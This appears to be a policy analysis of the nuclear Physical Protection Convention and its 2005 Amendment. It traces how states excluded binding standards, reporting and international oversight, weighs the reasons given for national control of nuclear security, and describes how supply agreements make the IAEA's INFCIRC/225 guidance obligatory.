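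| Where the plutonium is | Do the treaty's protection levels apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a store at the English plant | No | Domestic storage |
| On the road to an English port | Yes | It has left the shipper's facility |
| In temporary storage at the port | Yes | The storage is part of the international journey |
| At sea | Yes | The international journey continues |
| On the road from the Japanese port | Yes | It has not reached the receiver's facility |
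| In a store at the Japanese facility | No | Domestic storage |
| On the road to a Japanese fuel factory a few years later | No | Domestic transport |

While the batch of plutonium waits at the port, the treaty requires it to be kept in a protected area that only people vetted as trustworthy may enter, with guards in close communication with a response force. When the plutonium was at the plant a day earlier, the treaty left its protection to the British government, so that protection may have been better or much worse.

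If thieves had emptied the English store before the shipment, Britain would have had to treat the theft as a crime and tell other states that appeared to be affected about it. But leaving the store poorly guarded would not have broken the treaty.

Protection at sea depends partly on whose ship carries the cargo. Article 3 binds Britain or Japan if the ship is under that country's jurisdiction, but it does not bind a third country whose flag the ship flies, because the duty covers only transport to or from the flag state. In that case, protection depends on the assurances that Britain must obtain before it allows the export. If the Japanese company later sent the plutonium to the fuel factory by sea through international waters, Article 4 would require Japan to apply the Annex I levels again until it arrived, even though the journey is domestic.

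## What did states rule out when they amended the treaty?

In June 1998 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, wrote to other foreign ministers to recommend a stronger Physical Protection Convention, and American diplomats circulated a draft later that year. As in 1977, the United States wanted the treaty to oblige governments to protect civil nuclear material inside their own borders. The talks took seven years and left a much clearer record than those of the 1970s, because the experts who prepared the new text wrote down what it must not contain.

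### The American draft of 1998

As Bunn describes the draft, the convention would have covered civil material in domestic use, storage and transport. Each party's measures would "at a minimum provide protection comparable to" the current version of INFCIRC/225. Later IAEA revisions would bind a party only once that party had accepted them. Each party would report to the IAEA on its physical protection at least every five years, and the parties could discuss the reports at a conference held every five years.

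The draft did not provide for inspections or peer review visits. A party could cite its own secrecy laws to refuse a request for specific information, and military material stayed outside the convention. If a research reactor held enough highly enriched uranium to fall into Category I, its government would have had to keep the fuel in something comparable to the "inner area" within a "protected area" that INFCIRC/225 recommends. It would also have had to describe its arrangements to the IAEA twice a decade, but not to let anyone from abroad inspect them.

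The United States was asking other countries to do less than its own Department of Energy aimed to do. In 1997 the department adopted the goal of guarding bomb-usable material as closely as nuclear weapons, which implied two fences around a storage vault and a rule that nobody enters it alone. The fourth revision of INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA issued in 1999, did not recommend the fences and recommended escorts only for temporary workers. Bunn also found that the department had so far changed little in practice.

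### The European objection

In November 1999 the Director General convened experts from some 40 countries in Vienna to discuss whether the convention needed revising. IAEA staff listed three main gaps. The convention did not oblige parties to protect domestic material, protect facilities from sabotage, or do anything about material under military control. They argued that the need had grown because of reported smuggling cases, the privatisation of nuclear power in several countries, and the civil use of material from dismantled weapons.

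In a note dated 22 October, Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom had already called it "inopportune" to consider the case for revision. They first wanted studies of how likely illicit trafficking was and what existing training and assistance programmes had achieved. All except Sweden had belonged to the European Community in 1979, when it made the narrow scope a condition of joining the convention. In Bunn's account of the note, the five states questioned the need for revision and its timing but did not reject a domestic obligation in principle.

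The other experts accepted the proposal for further study and set up a smaller working group. The United States then gave up much of its draft in a statement it circulated. It still wanted the convention to cover domestic material, but it would no longer seek INFCIRC/225 as a minimum and would accept wording such as "giving due consideration" to it. It also dropped the periodic reports and asked for some other way for parties to show they were complying.

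Bunn calls these major concessions, and the change in wording was large. If a treaty requires "comparable" protection, other parties can check a country's regulations against the recommendations and point out what is missing. A government that only has to give the recommendations "due consideration" can read them, reject them and still comply with the treaty.

### Five exclusions

The working group agreed its report in January 2001, and the full expert meeting adopted its own in May. The IAEA's staff summarised the result for the Board of Governors in a paper numbered GOV/2001/41, which the Agency reproduced in the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001). The experts found "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime" and recommended drafting a "well defined amendment". It should extend the convention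 to domestic material and to sabotage, and it should deal with national responsibility, confidentiality, definitions and a set of basic principles. It should "clearly exclude" five subjects:

- a requirement to report to the international community on how a state carries out physical protection
- a peer review mechanism
- mandatory application of INFCIRC/225, whether by direct reference or through "due consideration"
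- mandatory international oversight of physical protection measures
- nuclear material and facilities for military use

The third item contains the phrase that the United States had offered as a compromise eighteen months earlier. Some of the governments represented would not accept even a treaty duty to consider the IAEA's recommendations. The second and fourth items rule out more than the 1998 draft had proposed, since that draft included neither peer review nor inspection. Bunn and Steinhausler write that the American experts supported verification but could not overcome the opposition, so somebody probably raised the idea during the meetings. The experts also opposed any procedure for raising the convention's protection standards later without another full amendment.

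Given this resistance, it is a little surprising that the experts recommended an amendment at all. Bunn and Steinhausler list three considerations that helped:

- All the material in the smuggling cases known to the IAEA seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport, which the convention's protection levels did not cover.
- Experts from developing countries said they had trouble persuading their legislatures to pass laws and spend money on physical protection when no treaty required it.
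- The amount of civil material under safeguards had grown sixfold since the late 1970s.

The second consideration is easy to overlook. For the officials in those countries, an international obligation would have been useful in arguments at home.

According to the account by Australia's safeguards office, a permanent member of the group, in DFAT's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, part of an annual report on the Australian foreign ministry's website, the experts had not reached consensus after 18 months that the convention should be revised. Some members remained unconvinced, but none was willing to drop the matter, so the group recommended that lawyers and technical experts draft a text for governments to consider. The list of exclusions probably made this possible, because governments with doubts knew what the draft would leave out.

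### 11 September 2001

The Board took up the paper on 11 September 2001 and was in session during the attacks on the United States. The chairman's summary of the discussion does not mention the attacks. Several members supported revision, others wanted more study, and one stressed what the amendment should cover and exclude. The Board took note of the experts' recommendations and welcomed a drafting meeting that the Director General had called for December.

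The experts had settled the exclusions in May, so the attacks of 11 September cannot have influenced them. The attacks could have led governments to reconsider, and the General Conference had an early chance to do so when it met later that month. In a resolution of 21 September, *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (IAEA, 2001), it asked the Director General to review all the Agency's work relevant to preventing nuclear terrorism. But it welcomed the drafting of a treaty amendment "as referred to in paragraph 5" of the Board paper, the paragraph that contains the five exclusions. It also noted that responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely" with the state concerned. Bunn and Steinhausler, writing that autumn, hoped that the drafters might now add some form of verification or reporting.

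A French statement from July 2005, in the IAEA's official record of the amendment conference, is the best evidence of what the attacks did change. France had signed the "inopportune" note, and its delegation admitted that at the time "not everyone was convinced that amendment was called for". The delegation said terrorism had changed that and had made it particularly necessary to cover domestic material and facilities. But France, which had also chaired the group that drafted the amendment, defended the exclusions by citing the primary responsibility of states, the confidentiality of protective measures and its own military programme. The delegation said that what had been "envisageable for conventions on nuclear safety" was not so for nuclear security.

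The list of the amendment's sponsors shows a similar shift. Austria and 24 other states, including France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, proposed the text in July 2004. Belgium and Germany did not sponsor it, although both took part in the conference that adopted it by consensus a year later. The attacks therefore seem to have changed some doubters' minds about the treaty's scope but not about oversight. They may have mattered less than they seem to, because a delegation speaking in 2005 had good diplomatic reasons to credit the change to terrorism, and the experts had recommended a domestic duty before the attacks.

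### The twelve Fundamental Principles

On 11 September the Board also endorsed a short document, "Physical Protection Objectives and Fundamental Principles", which experts had compiled from the fourth revision of INFCIRC/225. According to DFAT, the experts drew on earlier work for the nuclear safety convention. The Board insisted that the principles were no substitute for the treaty or for INFCIRC/225. They were the IAEA's first "Security Fundamentals", eleven years before the Board endorsed the fuller text that now heads the Nuclear Security Series. The drafters then copied the principles into the Amendment.

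Under Principle A, responsibility for establishing, implementing and maintaining physical protection within a state rests "entirely" with that state. Principle B extends this responsibility to international transport until another state properly takes it over. The next three describe a national system with laws that provide for licensing, inspection and sanctions (C), a regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy (D), and licence holders who bear prime responsibility for protection (E). Under Principle F, organisations should give due priority to security culture, meaning attitudes that lead staff to take security seriously.

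Most of the other principles concern the design of protection. Protection should be stricter for material that is more attractive to thieves or more dangerous if misused (H), and an attacker should have to overcome several layers of it (I). There should be quality assurance (J), contingency plans that operators and authorities rehearse (K), and rules to keep sensitive information confidential (L).

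Principle G is a single sentence, but it may matter more than any of these. Under it, physical protection "should be based on the State's current evaluation of the threat". Guards, walls and sensors can be judged adequate only against an assumed attack. Many governments set out that assumption in a design basis threat, which describes the attacker capabilities a facility must defeat. For its strictest storage standard, the United States assumed a violent group with guns and vehicles, possibly including a helicopter, and an insider who knew how the material was protected. Another government might assume a lone burglar. If both evaluations are sincere and current, both countries satisfy Principle G even though their vaults will be very different.

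Governments held very different views of the threat. Bunn cites a survey of 19 countries based on accounts their experts gave in 1997. Ten countries named terrorists seeking material as a possible threat, five named ordinary thieves, and five named saboteurs. Only Russia and the United States named all three, and seven countries gave no information. Only four said they required vehicle barriers where they kept bomb-usable material. Making INFCIRC/225 mandatory would not have removed these differences, because its fourth revision called a design basis threat "essential" but did not suggest a minimum one.

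Principle A gives the state sole responsibility for the system, and Principle G reinforces this by letting the state choose the standard for judging whether the system is good enough. Principle C requires inspection and effective sanctions, but the inspectors answer to the same government.

### The last disputes

The drafting group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003, with about 50 states at each meeting. By the French account, it agreed on more than 90 per cent of the text. Governments then disagreed over how the convention should treat armed forces. One clause exempted some military activities, and countries including Mexico, Cuba and Pakistan worried that it left room for attacks on civil nuclear plants. China proposed adding that nothing in the convention authorises force against such plants, and Russia's delegation gave this proposal most of the credit for the agreement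 that followed. By January 2005, a majority of the parties had asked for a conference, which opened in Vienna on 4 July with 88 states and Euratom taking part.

Nobody commented when the conference's main committee reached the clause that makes physical protection entirely the responsibility of each state. Pakistan later said it had joined the consensus on that understanding, among others. Delegates argued at length over the military clause and over whether to treat damage to the environment as a crime.

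States also ruled out extending the convention to all radioactive material, including the sources used in medicine and industry. Paraguay had proposed this, but the American delegate replied that the US regulator "would not relish" having to organise protection for every radium source and dental surgery, and several others said the change was too large to make in a week. Paraguay withdrew the proposal. The committee noted the value of a binding instrument on such material but did not start work on one.

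The conference adopted the Amendment on 8 July, the day after bombers killed passengers on London's transport system. Many delegates said the attack showed why the Amendment was needed, but the conference left the 2001 exclusions in place.

### Reading the Amendment

The IAEA Director General's report on the conference contains the full text. Its main duties and their qualifications are as follows.

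| Article | What a party must do | What qualifies the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2A.1 | Maintain a system to protect civil material and facilities against theft and sabotage, recover missing material and limit the radiological effects of sabotage | The system must be "appropriate" |
| 2A.2 | Have laws on physical protection, an authority to carry them out, and other necessary measures | The other measures must be "appropriate" |
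| 2A.3 | Apply the twelve Fundamental Principles | "insofar as is reasonable and practicable" |
| 5.2 | After a theft or credible threat of one, tell states that seem to be concerned and help any state that asks to recover the material | National law; "maximum feasible extent" |
| 5.3 | Act on knowledge of a sabotage threat in another state, and alert states that radiation is likely to reach | The party decides which steps are appropriate |
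| 7 | Make theft, smuggling and sabotage crimes, along with organising them | The smuggling offence covers only acts "without lawful authority" |

The phrase "reasonable and practicable" limits only the Fundamental Principles, not the duties to have a law and a responsible authority. If the research reactor's government had joined the Amendment but had no such law or authority, it would plainly be in breach. If it had both but posted two unarmed guards at the fuel store, another party would have to argue that the system was not "appropriate", and the Amendment provides no figures or levels to support that argument.

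The drafters did not extend the levels in Annex I of the original convention to domestic material, though they could have. The new Article 2 brings domestic material under the convention but limits Articles 3 and 4, which contain the duty to apply those levels, to international transport. For the plutonium returning from England to Japan, Britain now has a duty to protect the batch while it is in the English store, but the Annex I levels still apply only once it leaves.

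Article 5 makes the same distinction. Parties "shall" consult one another, as appropriate, about protecting material in international transport, but a party "may" consult others about domestic protection.

Governments disagreed about how firmly the Amendment should impose the principles. Argentina objected to the verb "apply" because it blurred the difference between a principle and a legal rule, and wanted parties only to have "regard" to the principles. Japan wanted to move them into an annex. Both proposals failed. The United States, which had started the process, strongly supported the qualification. A State Department official told US senators that flexibility in applying the principles was "a bottom-line requirement for the United States and many other States", as recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*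 (2008). The official explained that the Amendment had to suit both countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with no nuclear material.

That is a fair reason for some flexibility, but a qualification could have been limited to countries with little to protect. Apart from Principles A and B, the principles mostly say what a state "should" do, so a party must apply recommendations as far as is reasonable. The principle of state responsibility is the exception, because Article 2.2 repeats it without the "reasonable and practicable" limit.

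Article 2A.4 lets a party exempt material if it "reasonably decides" that the material does not need the system. The United Kingdom proposed this in June 2002, with Belgium's support, so that very small quantities could stay outside nuclear regulation. Some negotiators thought the graded approach of Principle H could deal with such cases. The United Kingdom held that grading should determine which measures apply, not whether any system applies. The published text sets no upper limit on the quantity, but it lists factors for the party to weigh, including its own evaluation of the threat.

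The Amendment's firmest obligations concern criminals. Parties must punish the listed offences and, under a new Article 11A, cannot refuse extradition solely because an offence was political. These provisions make it harder for a thief or saboteur to find refuge abroad, but they apply mostly once somebody has tried to steal the material or attack the plant.

### Which exclusions survived?

The Amendment does not mention INFCIRC/225 by name. The preamble, which creates no duties, recognises "internationally formulated physical protection recommendations" which "can provide guidance". Parties do not have to report on their physical protection measures or accept peer review, and no international body oversees what they do. Article 6 still lets them withhold sensitive information.

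The amended convention expressly excludes military material. The original only implied this exclusion with the words "peaceful purposes". US officials told the Senate committee that several countries had tried to weaken the exclusion during the negotiations, so the drafters made it explicit.

The regular conferences proposed in the 1998 draft were not on the list of exclusions, but the Amendment does not include them. It keeps the arrangement in Article 16 of the original convention, with one review conference after five years and later ones, at least five years apart, only if a majority of the parties asks. The first five years now run from the Amendment's entry into force. The American draft would have had such meetings discuss national reports. Under the Amendment, the parties' only regular reporting duty is the old one to inform the IAEA of their laws, which most had neglected in the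 1990s.

A state that suspected another of failing to protect its plutonium could try the convention's procedure for settling disputes, which can lead to a binding decision. But parties may opt out of this procedure, and the Senate committee recommended that the United States do so for the Amendment. The committee also heard that American regulators would need no new rules on physical protection because existing practice already met the requirements, so for the United States, which had proposed the Amendment, it was chiefly a way to influence other states.

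### Entry into force and review

Ratification was slow. Two-thirds of the parties to the original convention had to accept the Amendment before it took effect. The convention sets no date for counting the parties, so each new one could raise the number needed. In 2008 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put that number at 87, and 17 states had ratified by that July. The United Kingdom, one of the sponsors, had still not ratified a year later, according to the cover of the British government's printed copy of the text. In December 2012 Director General Amano called the Amendment an "important area of unfinished business" (Dalton 2012, *IAEA Head Calls For Ratification Of Nuclear Security Amendment*).

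The amendment entered into force in May 2016. "It has taken us nearly 11 years to get here," Amano said, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. The original convention took about seven years to enter into force after it opened for signature. Governments were evidently slow to accept even an obligation that let them decide the level of protection, though some of the delay was probably legislative. The United States, for example, had to create new criminal offences before it could ratify.

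The first review conference was in Vienna in 2022. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 138 parties to the Amendment, about 25 fewer than the original convention has. If the five years run from the 2022 meeting, the next conference could take place in 2027 at the earliest, and about 70 parties would have to request it.

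## Are the reasons for national control good ones?

Over three decades of talks, governments gave several reasons for keeping nuclear security under national control, and outside analysts suggested others. The official record does little to clarify these reasons. The IAEA's paper of August 2001 lists the five subjects that experts wanted to keep out of the treaty amendment, but gives no reason for excluding any of them. The reasons have to be found in other sources, such as the 1974 cable from Paris, conference speeches, papers by national experts and articles by people who followed the talks.

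A reason for national control may justify some forms of it but not others. A government may want to keep the layout of a vault's alarms secret, avoid any binding minimum standard for the vault's security, or keep foreign experts away from it altogether. A good argument for keeping the alarm layout secret may not justify rejecting a binding minimum or excluding foreign experts.

### What other countries have at stake

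Other countries' case for having a say in a state's nuclear security is that a theft there could cause harm elsewhere. Stolen material does cross borders. *Strengthening Nuclear Security Against Terrorists and Theives Through Better Training* (Bunn, Steinhausler and Zaitseva, 2001) describes how police in Italy arrested smugglers in 1998 with uranium stolen some years earlier from a research reactor in the Congo. The uranium was 19.9 per cent enriched, just under the threshold for highly enriched uranium, and they class it as not usable in weapons. Bunn and Steinhausler describe a more serious case, in which the authorities in Prague seized several kilograms of highly enriched uranium that had come from Russia, and the gang involved had members in four countries.

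Bunn and colleagues also estimate how many people a crude bomb containing 40 kg of highly enriched uranium would have killed at the World Trade Center in New York during business hours. Extrapolating from Hiroshima, they put the immediate deaths at more than 20,000 in the buildings and perhaps 120,000 more nearby. This assumes that a group had collected far more material than turned up in Prague and had built a working weapon. The chance of that may be small, but the victims could easily live in a country that had no part in guarding the uranium.

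The IAEA has acknowledged this interest. Hans Blix, then Director General, wrote in the preface to the 1993 revision of INFCIRC/225 that responsibility for physical protection rests entirely with each government. He added that it is "not a matter of indifference to other States" whether the government fulfils it, and the 1999 revision kept this sentence. In *Enforcing International Standards*, published in Arms Control Today, Bunn takes the sentence to imply that required standards would be better than discretionary ones. That reads a lot into it, because Blix wrote that other states have an interest but not what they may do about it. The introduction to the Fundamental Principles of 2001 repeats the point about national responsibility but omits the remark about indifference. Even so, a government that accepts both of Blix's points needs a further reason for giving other countries no say.

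The argument that weak security in one country can harm others is strongest for material that could be used in a bomb, and weaker for ordinary power-station fuel and for sabotage. A binding rule that covered only stores of Category I material would address most of this concern.

### Secrecy

Governments have openly cited confidentiality as a reason for national control. Goldschmidt raised it in Paris in 1974, and the French delegation did so again in 2005. Bunn reports the general argument that terrorists would use information about physical protection to get past it.

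Comparing security with safety strengthens the argument for national control. An engineer who finds a faulty valve can warn every other plant with the same model, and the publicity does not make the valve more likely to fail. But a report that the sensors on one side of a fence are not working helps a thief until somebody repairs them. If governments sent such reports to the IAEA, the collection would be worth stealing, and nobody could undo a leak.

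However, governments already trust the IAEA with sensitive information. Article VII of the Statute forbids the Agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. At the research reactor, safeguards inspectors know how much highly enriched uranium there is and which room holds it, and both facts would be useful to a thief. For peer reviews of security, Bunn suggested borrowing the "managed access" procedures of some arms control agreements, which protect confidential matters during a visit. Bunn also pointed out that some states had already described their practices at conferences in considerable detail, and proposed a standard questionnaire so that others could compare the answers.

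The comparison with safeguards is limited because a frank security report would describe how to reach the material, while a safeguards report concerns whether it is there. Some governments would also worry about the inspector's nationality. The need for secrecy is therefore a serious argument against detailed reports and unrestricted visits.

The need for secrecy is a poor argument against common rules, because a rule does not have to describe any particular site. Annex I of the Physical Protection Convention is public, and Bunn described the American standard for storing nuclear weapons, including its two fences and two-person rule, in a journal article. Publishing the minimum threat that sites must be protected against is a little riskier, because attackers would know what they had to exceed. But a government could plan for more than the minimum and keep the difference secret.

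### Threats that differ by country

This reason is also well documented. According to Jenkins, those who drafted INFCIRC/225 recognised that countries differ in the threats they perceive and in their cultures, legal systems and histories, and accepted that protection would reasonably vary. The *Annual Report 2000-2001* (2001) of ASNO, Australia's safeguards office, notes that some people saw the document's non-binding status as one of its strengths, given the nature of physical protection.

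Japan was the best example. At an IAEA conference in 1997, a Japanese expert described a stable society with a good police force and family registers that made it easy to confirm who people were. Another Japanese expert, speaking at Stanford University that year, said the country had adopted "no specific measures" against theft by insiders. If both were right about the danger, a rule that assumed American levels of violence would have made Japan pay for defences against a very unlikely attack.

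However, the local crime rate reflects only part of the threat, because thieves can travel. Jenkins argues that terrorists may seek out one of the least protected facilities to steal from. A country with little crime and light protection might therefore attract them.

National assessments can also be out of date. In Soviet times, theft by insiders did not appear to be a significant threat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian nuclear regulator reviewed the known thefts from the facilities it oversaw and found that every one had involved an insider. The protection and accounting systems then in place had detected none of them. The Japanese government first put armed guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the danger from Japanese criminals had presumably not changed.

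In *Enforcing International Standards*, Bunn asked what the 2005 Amendment requires of a country that does not feel threatened by terrorists or thieves. Because of Principle G, it requires little beyond a law, a regulator and an "appropriate" system. Bunn accepted that no rule could cover every plausible threat in detail and wanted only some agreement on the major ones. A minimum standard could, for instance, assume a few armed attackers helped by one employee, and let each government add what its own situation required. The IAEA seems to have had something similar in mind when it wrote in its guidance on the 1993 revision about promoting "uniformly high standards" of protection.

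### What experts from 19 countries reported

The main evidence on how much national practice varied is the survey of 19 countries that Bunn cites, which Kevin Harrington compiled for Sandia National Laboratories in 1999. Harrington did not send out a questionnaire, but drew on what experts had said about their own countries at two conferences in 1997, one at Stanford and one held by the IAEA. Bunn reports these results:

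| Subject | What the experts reported | Countries with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threats | Terrorists seeking material: 10 countries; ordinary theft: 5; sabotage: 5 | 7 |
| Vehicle barriers required for bomb-usable material | 4 countries (Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, United States) | Not stated |
| Unannounced inspections or tests by outsiders required | 2 countries (France, United States) | 7 |
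| Periodic routine inspections | 10 countries | 7 |
| Peer review by foreign experts | 4 countries | 7 |

Missing answers affect how some of these figures should be read. Only 12 of the 19 countries named any threat at all, and ten of those 12 named terrorists. Fifteen countries did not report a requirement for vehicle barriers, but some of them may still have had barriers. The counts are not entirely firm either. Bunn and Steinhausler, citing the same survey, write that 11 countries had designed their protection to deal with terrorism, though that may be a slightly different question from whether they perceived a threat.

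The survey shows that practice varied widely among countries with nuclear material. It cannot be used to rank the countries or identify the badly protected sites, because the speakers chose what to mention and nobody checked what they said. It is also nearly thirty years old. No office was collecting this information worldwide, so even a rough comparison depended on what experts happened to say at two conferences.

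More importantly, the survey cannot separate real differences in danger from differences in attention or money. Besides threat perception, it attributes the variation to what countries could afford, their laws and regulators, and attitudes towards such things as arming guards. *A Comparative Analysis of Approaches to the Protection of Fissile Materials*, the proceedings of the Stanford meeting, takes much the same view. Its preface, by the organisers, who included the university's security research centre, CISAC, describes national practices "shaped by custom, costs, and threat perception". Of these, only threat perception supports the claim that protection varies because threats do, since a country that posts fewer guards because it is short of money is no less attractive to thieves.

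### Police, guards and vetting

Morawiecki based national responsibility on the state's duty to keep public order, and Goldschmidt objected that IAEA inspection would interfere with the police. The argument is strong because a nuclear operator cannot provide security alone. Guards and barriers mostly delay attackers until the police or the army arrive. Only the state can gather intelligence on possible attackers, search criminal records and decide who may carry weapons. No international body could take over these tasks, and few governments would allow it.

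Countries also use these powers differently. According to Bunn, Britain and Japan disliked having armed guards at nuclear sites, although Britain kept armed forces nearby. Germany checked the criminal and other records of prospective employees but did not question their neighbours, as American investigators do. Japan considered the employer's ordinary checks enough, partly because staff generally worked together in large rooms and could see what their colleagues were doing.

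INFCIRC/225 already left room for differences between countries. Its 1999 revision no longer encouraged armed guards, but recommended compensating measures where guards were unarmed. The aim was for an armed response force to arrive in time to stop a theft. The revision also recommended that only people "whose trustworthiness has been determined" should have access to the most dangerous material, and left each government to choose how to determine it. A treaty could require such results and still let each government decide how to run its police.

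Governments had accepted binding rules of this kind by 1980. When plutonium waits at a port during an international shipment, Annex I requires vetted staff and guards who can quickly contact a response force. If these requirements are compatible with a state's authority over its police at a port, it is hard to see why they would not be at a plant.

Checking whether help would arrive in time is harder, because a foreign reviewer would have to learn where the police are stationed and how quickly they can move, which goes well beyond the plant. A government could reasonably refuse to disclose that and still accept a duty to have a response force.

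### Military stocks

France mentioned its military programme in 2005 when it defended the limits of the Amendment, so this motive is documented too. In some countries the same people and equipment handle civil and military material. According to Bunn, the US Department of Energy carried bomb-usable material in the same secure vehicles it used for weapons. A visitor who learned how the vehicles protected civil plutonium would also have learned something about how the United States moved its warheads.

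That would justify keeping foreign reviewers away from shared vehicles and sites, but only in countries with nuclear weapons. Bunn lists 12 countries that together held more than 180,000 kg of separated civil plutonium at the end of 1997. Six of them (Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland) had no nuclear weapons of their own. For the other six, the amended treaty already excludes military material, and Bunn proposed that the United States accept peer review only at civil facilities. Military stocks therefore cannot explain why the treaty sets no protection level for a civil store in Japan or Belgium.

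### Cost

Bunn and Steinhausler wrote that "perhaps" the nuclear industries of important developed countries opposed changes that would cost them money, but they named no company and cited no document. Their guess is plausible, since guards and barriers are expensive and bring in no revenue. Some officials at the US Department of Energy thought that bringing the department's own sites up to the 1999 recommendations could be costly, although nobody had yet done a thorough survey.

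Large plants seem able to afford security. British Nuclear Fuels estimated that security for all the plutonium operations at its Sellafield site cost about $15 million a year, while a single reprocessing plant there cost nearly $500 million a year to run. That is one operator's estimate from before September 2001, and security requirements have risen since. University research reactors have much smaller budgets. Bunn and colleagues write that such places are not used to worrying about thieves and saboteurs, and that their security has tended to be weaker than at government facilities.

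Cost can also be an argument for a common rule. If one country requires strong protection, its companies pay for something that foreign competitors may avoid. A binding minimum would apply to them all. A treaty could also have helped to free up public money. The experts from developing countries who had trouble persuading their legislatures without a treaty said privately that they also struggled to get budgets for protecting their facilities. Bunn and colleagues base this on the working group's final report and on interviews with some of the experts, so it is better documented than the supposed resistance of industry. They do not name the countries or say how many experts said this.

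These officials wanted less national discretion because their own governments were using it to put off spending. Countries could ask the IAEA to arrange a peer review, and donors often paid for improvements afterwards, but fewer countries had asked for a review than the Agency expected.

### Unequal or intrusive inspection

Goldschmidt's complaint about the police shows that at least one senior official thought inspection would be intrusive. The evidence on this motive is thinner for the talks of 1999–2001. Bunn and Steinhausler suggested that "perhaps" China and Russia feared inspections or a duty to report their practices to other countries. They also suggested that some European Union members could not believe that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia might threaten them. In the note of October 1999, five European states asked for studies of how likely trafficking was, which fits the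 second guess but does not confirm it. Neither guess should count as a government's stated position.

The worry about inequality is better founded. In the separate UN negotiations on nuclear terrorism, some developing countries objected to a convention that would not also prohibit the nuclear-weapon states from using their weapons. An inspection system for security could easily provoke a similar complaint. In *Enforcing International Standards*, Bunn proposes that safeguards inspectors also check physical protection on their routine visits. That would be cheap, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, so the checks would fall mainly on other countries. Bunn also found in 2000 that peer reviews had gone mostly to smaller and poorer countries.

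The United States had security weaknesses too. Bunn urged it to accept the 1999 recommendations as a minimum for its own bomb-usable material and to fix any site that fell short. Bunn and colleagues report that, according to a watchdog group, about half of recent security drills at ten American nuclear weapons facilities had failed. In several, the mock terrorists escaped with enough material to make a weapon. This could support national control, because American testers had exposed the weaknesses without any foreign inspector. It also shows that strict rules on paper are not enough, and in the 1997 survey only the United States and France reported requiring unannounced tests or inspections by outsiders.

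Unequal treatment is a reason to make the checks equal. In 1967, important American allies were among the critics of a proposed article in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that required safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States offered one of its own power plants for IAEA inspection, to show that inspectors need not disrupt the plant's work. Bunn, who took part in the negotiations, believes the offer helped win the allies over. That is a participant's judgement, and the offer did not remove the inequality, but it suggests that a country is more likely to persuade others to accept inspections if it accepts some itself.

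### What each reason can justify

Several of these reasons justify keeping details secret. A government has good reason to withhold site plans, guard rosters, transport schedules, the full design basis threat, and information about unrepaired weaknesses and police deployments. Where civil and military material share a site, it can reasonably withhold more. The 1998 American draft allowed for much of this by letting parties cite their secrecy laws.

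None of the reasons, as governments and analysts have put them, justifies having no binding minimum for bomb material. The argument that threats differ between countries would justify it only if some countries holding such material were so safe, even from foreign thieves, that a modest minimum would be wasted on them. The argument about cost would justify it only if some of these countries could not afford the minimum even with help. A better practical argument is that governments tend to weaken texts that will bind them. They narrowed the Physical Protection Convention in the 1970s, and after 1998 they removed every reference to INFCIRC/225 from the Amendment's operative articles. A binding minimum might have been set very low, and some finance ministries might have treated it as enough. That is a reason to keep detailed recommendations alongside a minimum. The experts from developing countries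 would probably have welcomed even a low one.

The case against an outside check is stronger, but it depends on the kind of check. Secrecy and police authority are strong reasons to refuse inspectors who may go anywhere and publish what they find, but much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential visit by experts the host has approved. To justify ruling out every check, a government would have to show that even the most limited one would help an attacker. That would be difficult to show if the check were only an annual notice to the IAEA that the national regulator had tested the research reactor's defences, without the results. Yet the experts of 2001 wanted the amendment to exclude any duty to report on how a state carries out physical protection, and that exclusion would have covered such a notice.

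## How has the guidance become obligatory by other routes?

Governments kept INFCIRC/225 out of the 2005 Amendment, but many are still legally bound to follow it for some of their nuclear material because they promised the country that supplied the material that they would. Some have also written the guidance into their own regulations or made a political pledge to meet it.

### Supply agreements

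Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010) report in *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require both parties to apply INFCIRC/225 to the nuclear material they cover. They describe similar provisions in American and Canadian agreements. All three worked for Australia's safeguards office, which administers the Australian agreements. A government that ignores the recommendations for such material breaks a treaty, though only its trading partner can hold it to account.

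If a store holds Australian uranium next to uranium from a supplier that set no conditions, the agreement covers only the Australian uranium. But the same fence will often surround both, so a condition on part of the stock may improve protection for the rest.

Since 1978, US law has required partners in nuclear trade to guarantee "adequate physical security" for what the United States supplies and for any plutonium they make with it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 27 US nuclear cooperation agreements then in force. All but three, which were negotiated before 1978, contained a physical security clause. The law does not define "adequate", but officials told GAO that they relied on partners to comply with the IAEA's recommendations.

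How strongly an agreement commits a government to the guidance depends on its wording. In one older agreement on IAEA technical assistance, the government promises only to be "guided by" INFCIRC/225, which is weaker than promising to apply it.

### One agreement, step by step

Suppose the United States supplied the research reactor's highly enriched uranium under an agreement that requires INFCIRC/225. Suppose the agreement also contains the consultation clause that the United States and Australia adopted in 2010, which Everton and colleagues quote.

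The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the export before the fuel leaves, on condition that the buyer maintains adequate physical security. The US government also asks the buyer's government to confirm in writing that the agreement will cover the fuel. A pending licence gives American officials some leverage. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site.

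Once the fuel arrives, the recommendations for its category become treaty obligations to the United States, which must also have approved the storage facility in advance.

If American officials later hear that the guards are poorly trained, they can insist on talks under the consultation clause, which makes the adequacy of protection "subject to review and consultation" periodically and whenever either party thinks the measures may need revising. They have no right to enter the building, but they could refuse to license the next shipment. They probably could not demand the fuel back, because the right of return that US law requires applies only if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The United States has never used that right.

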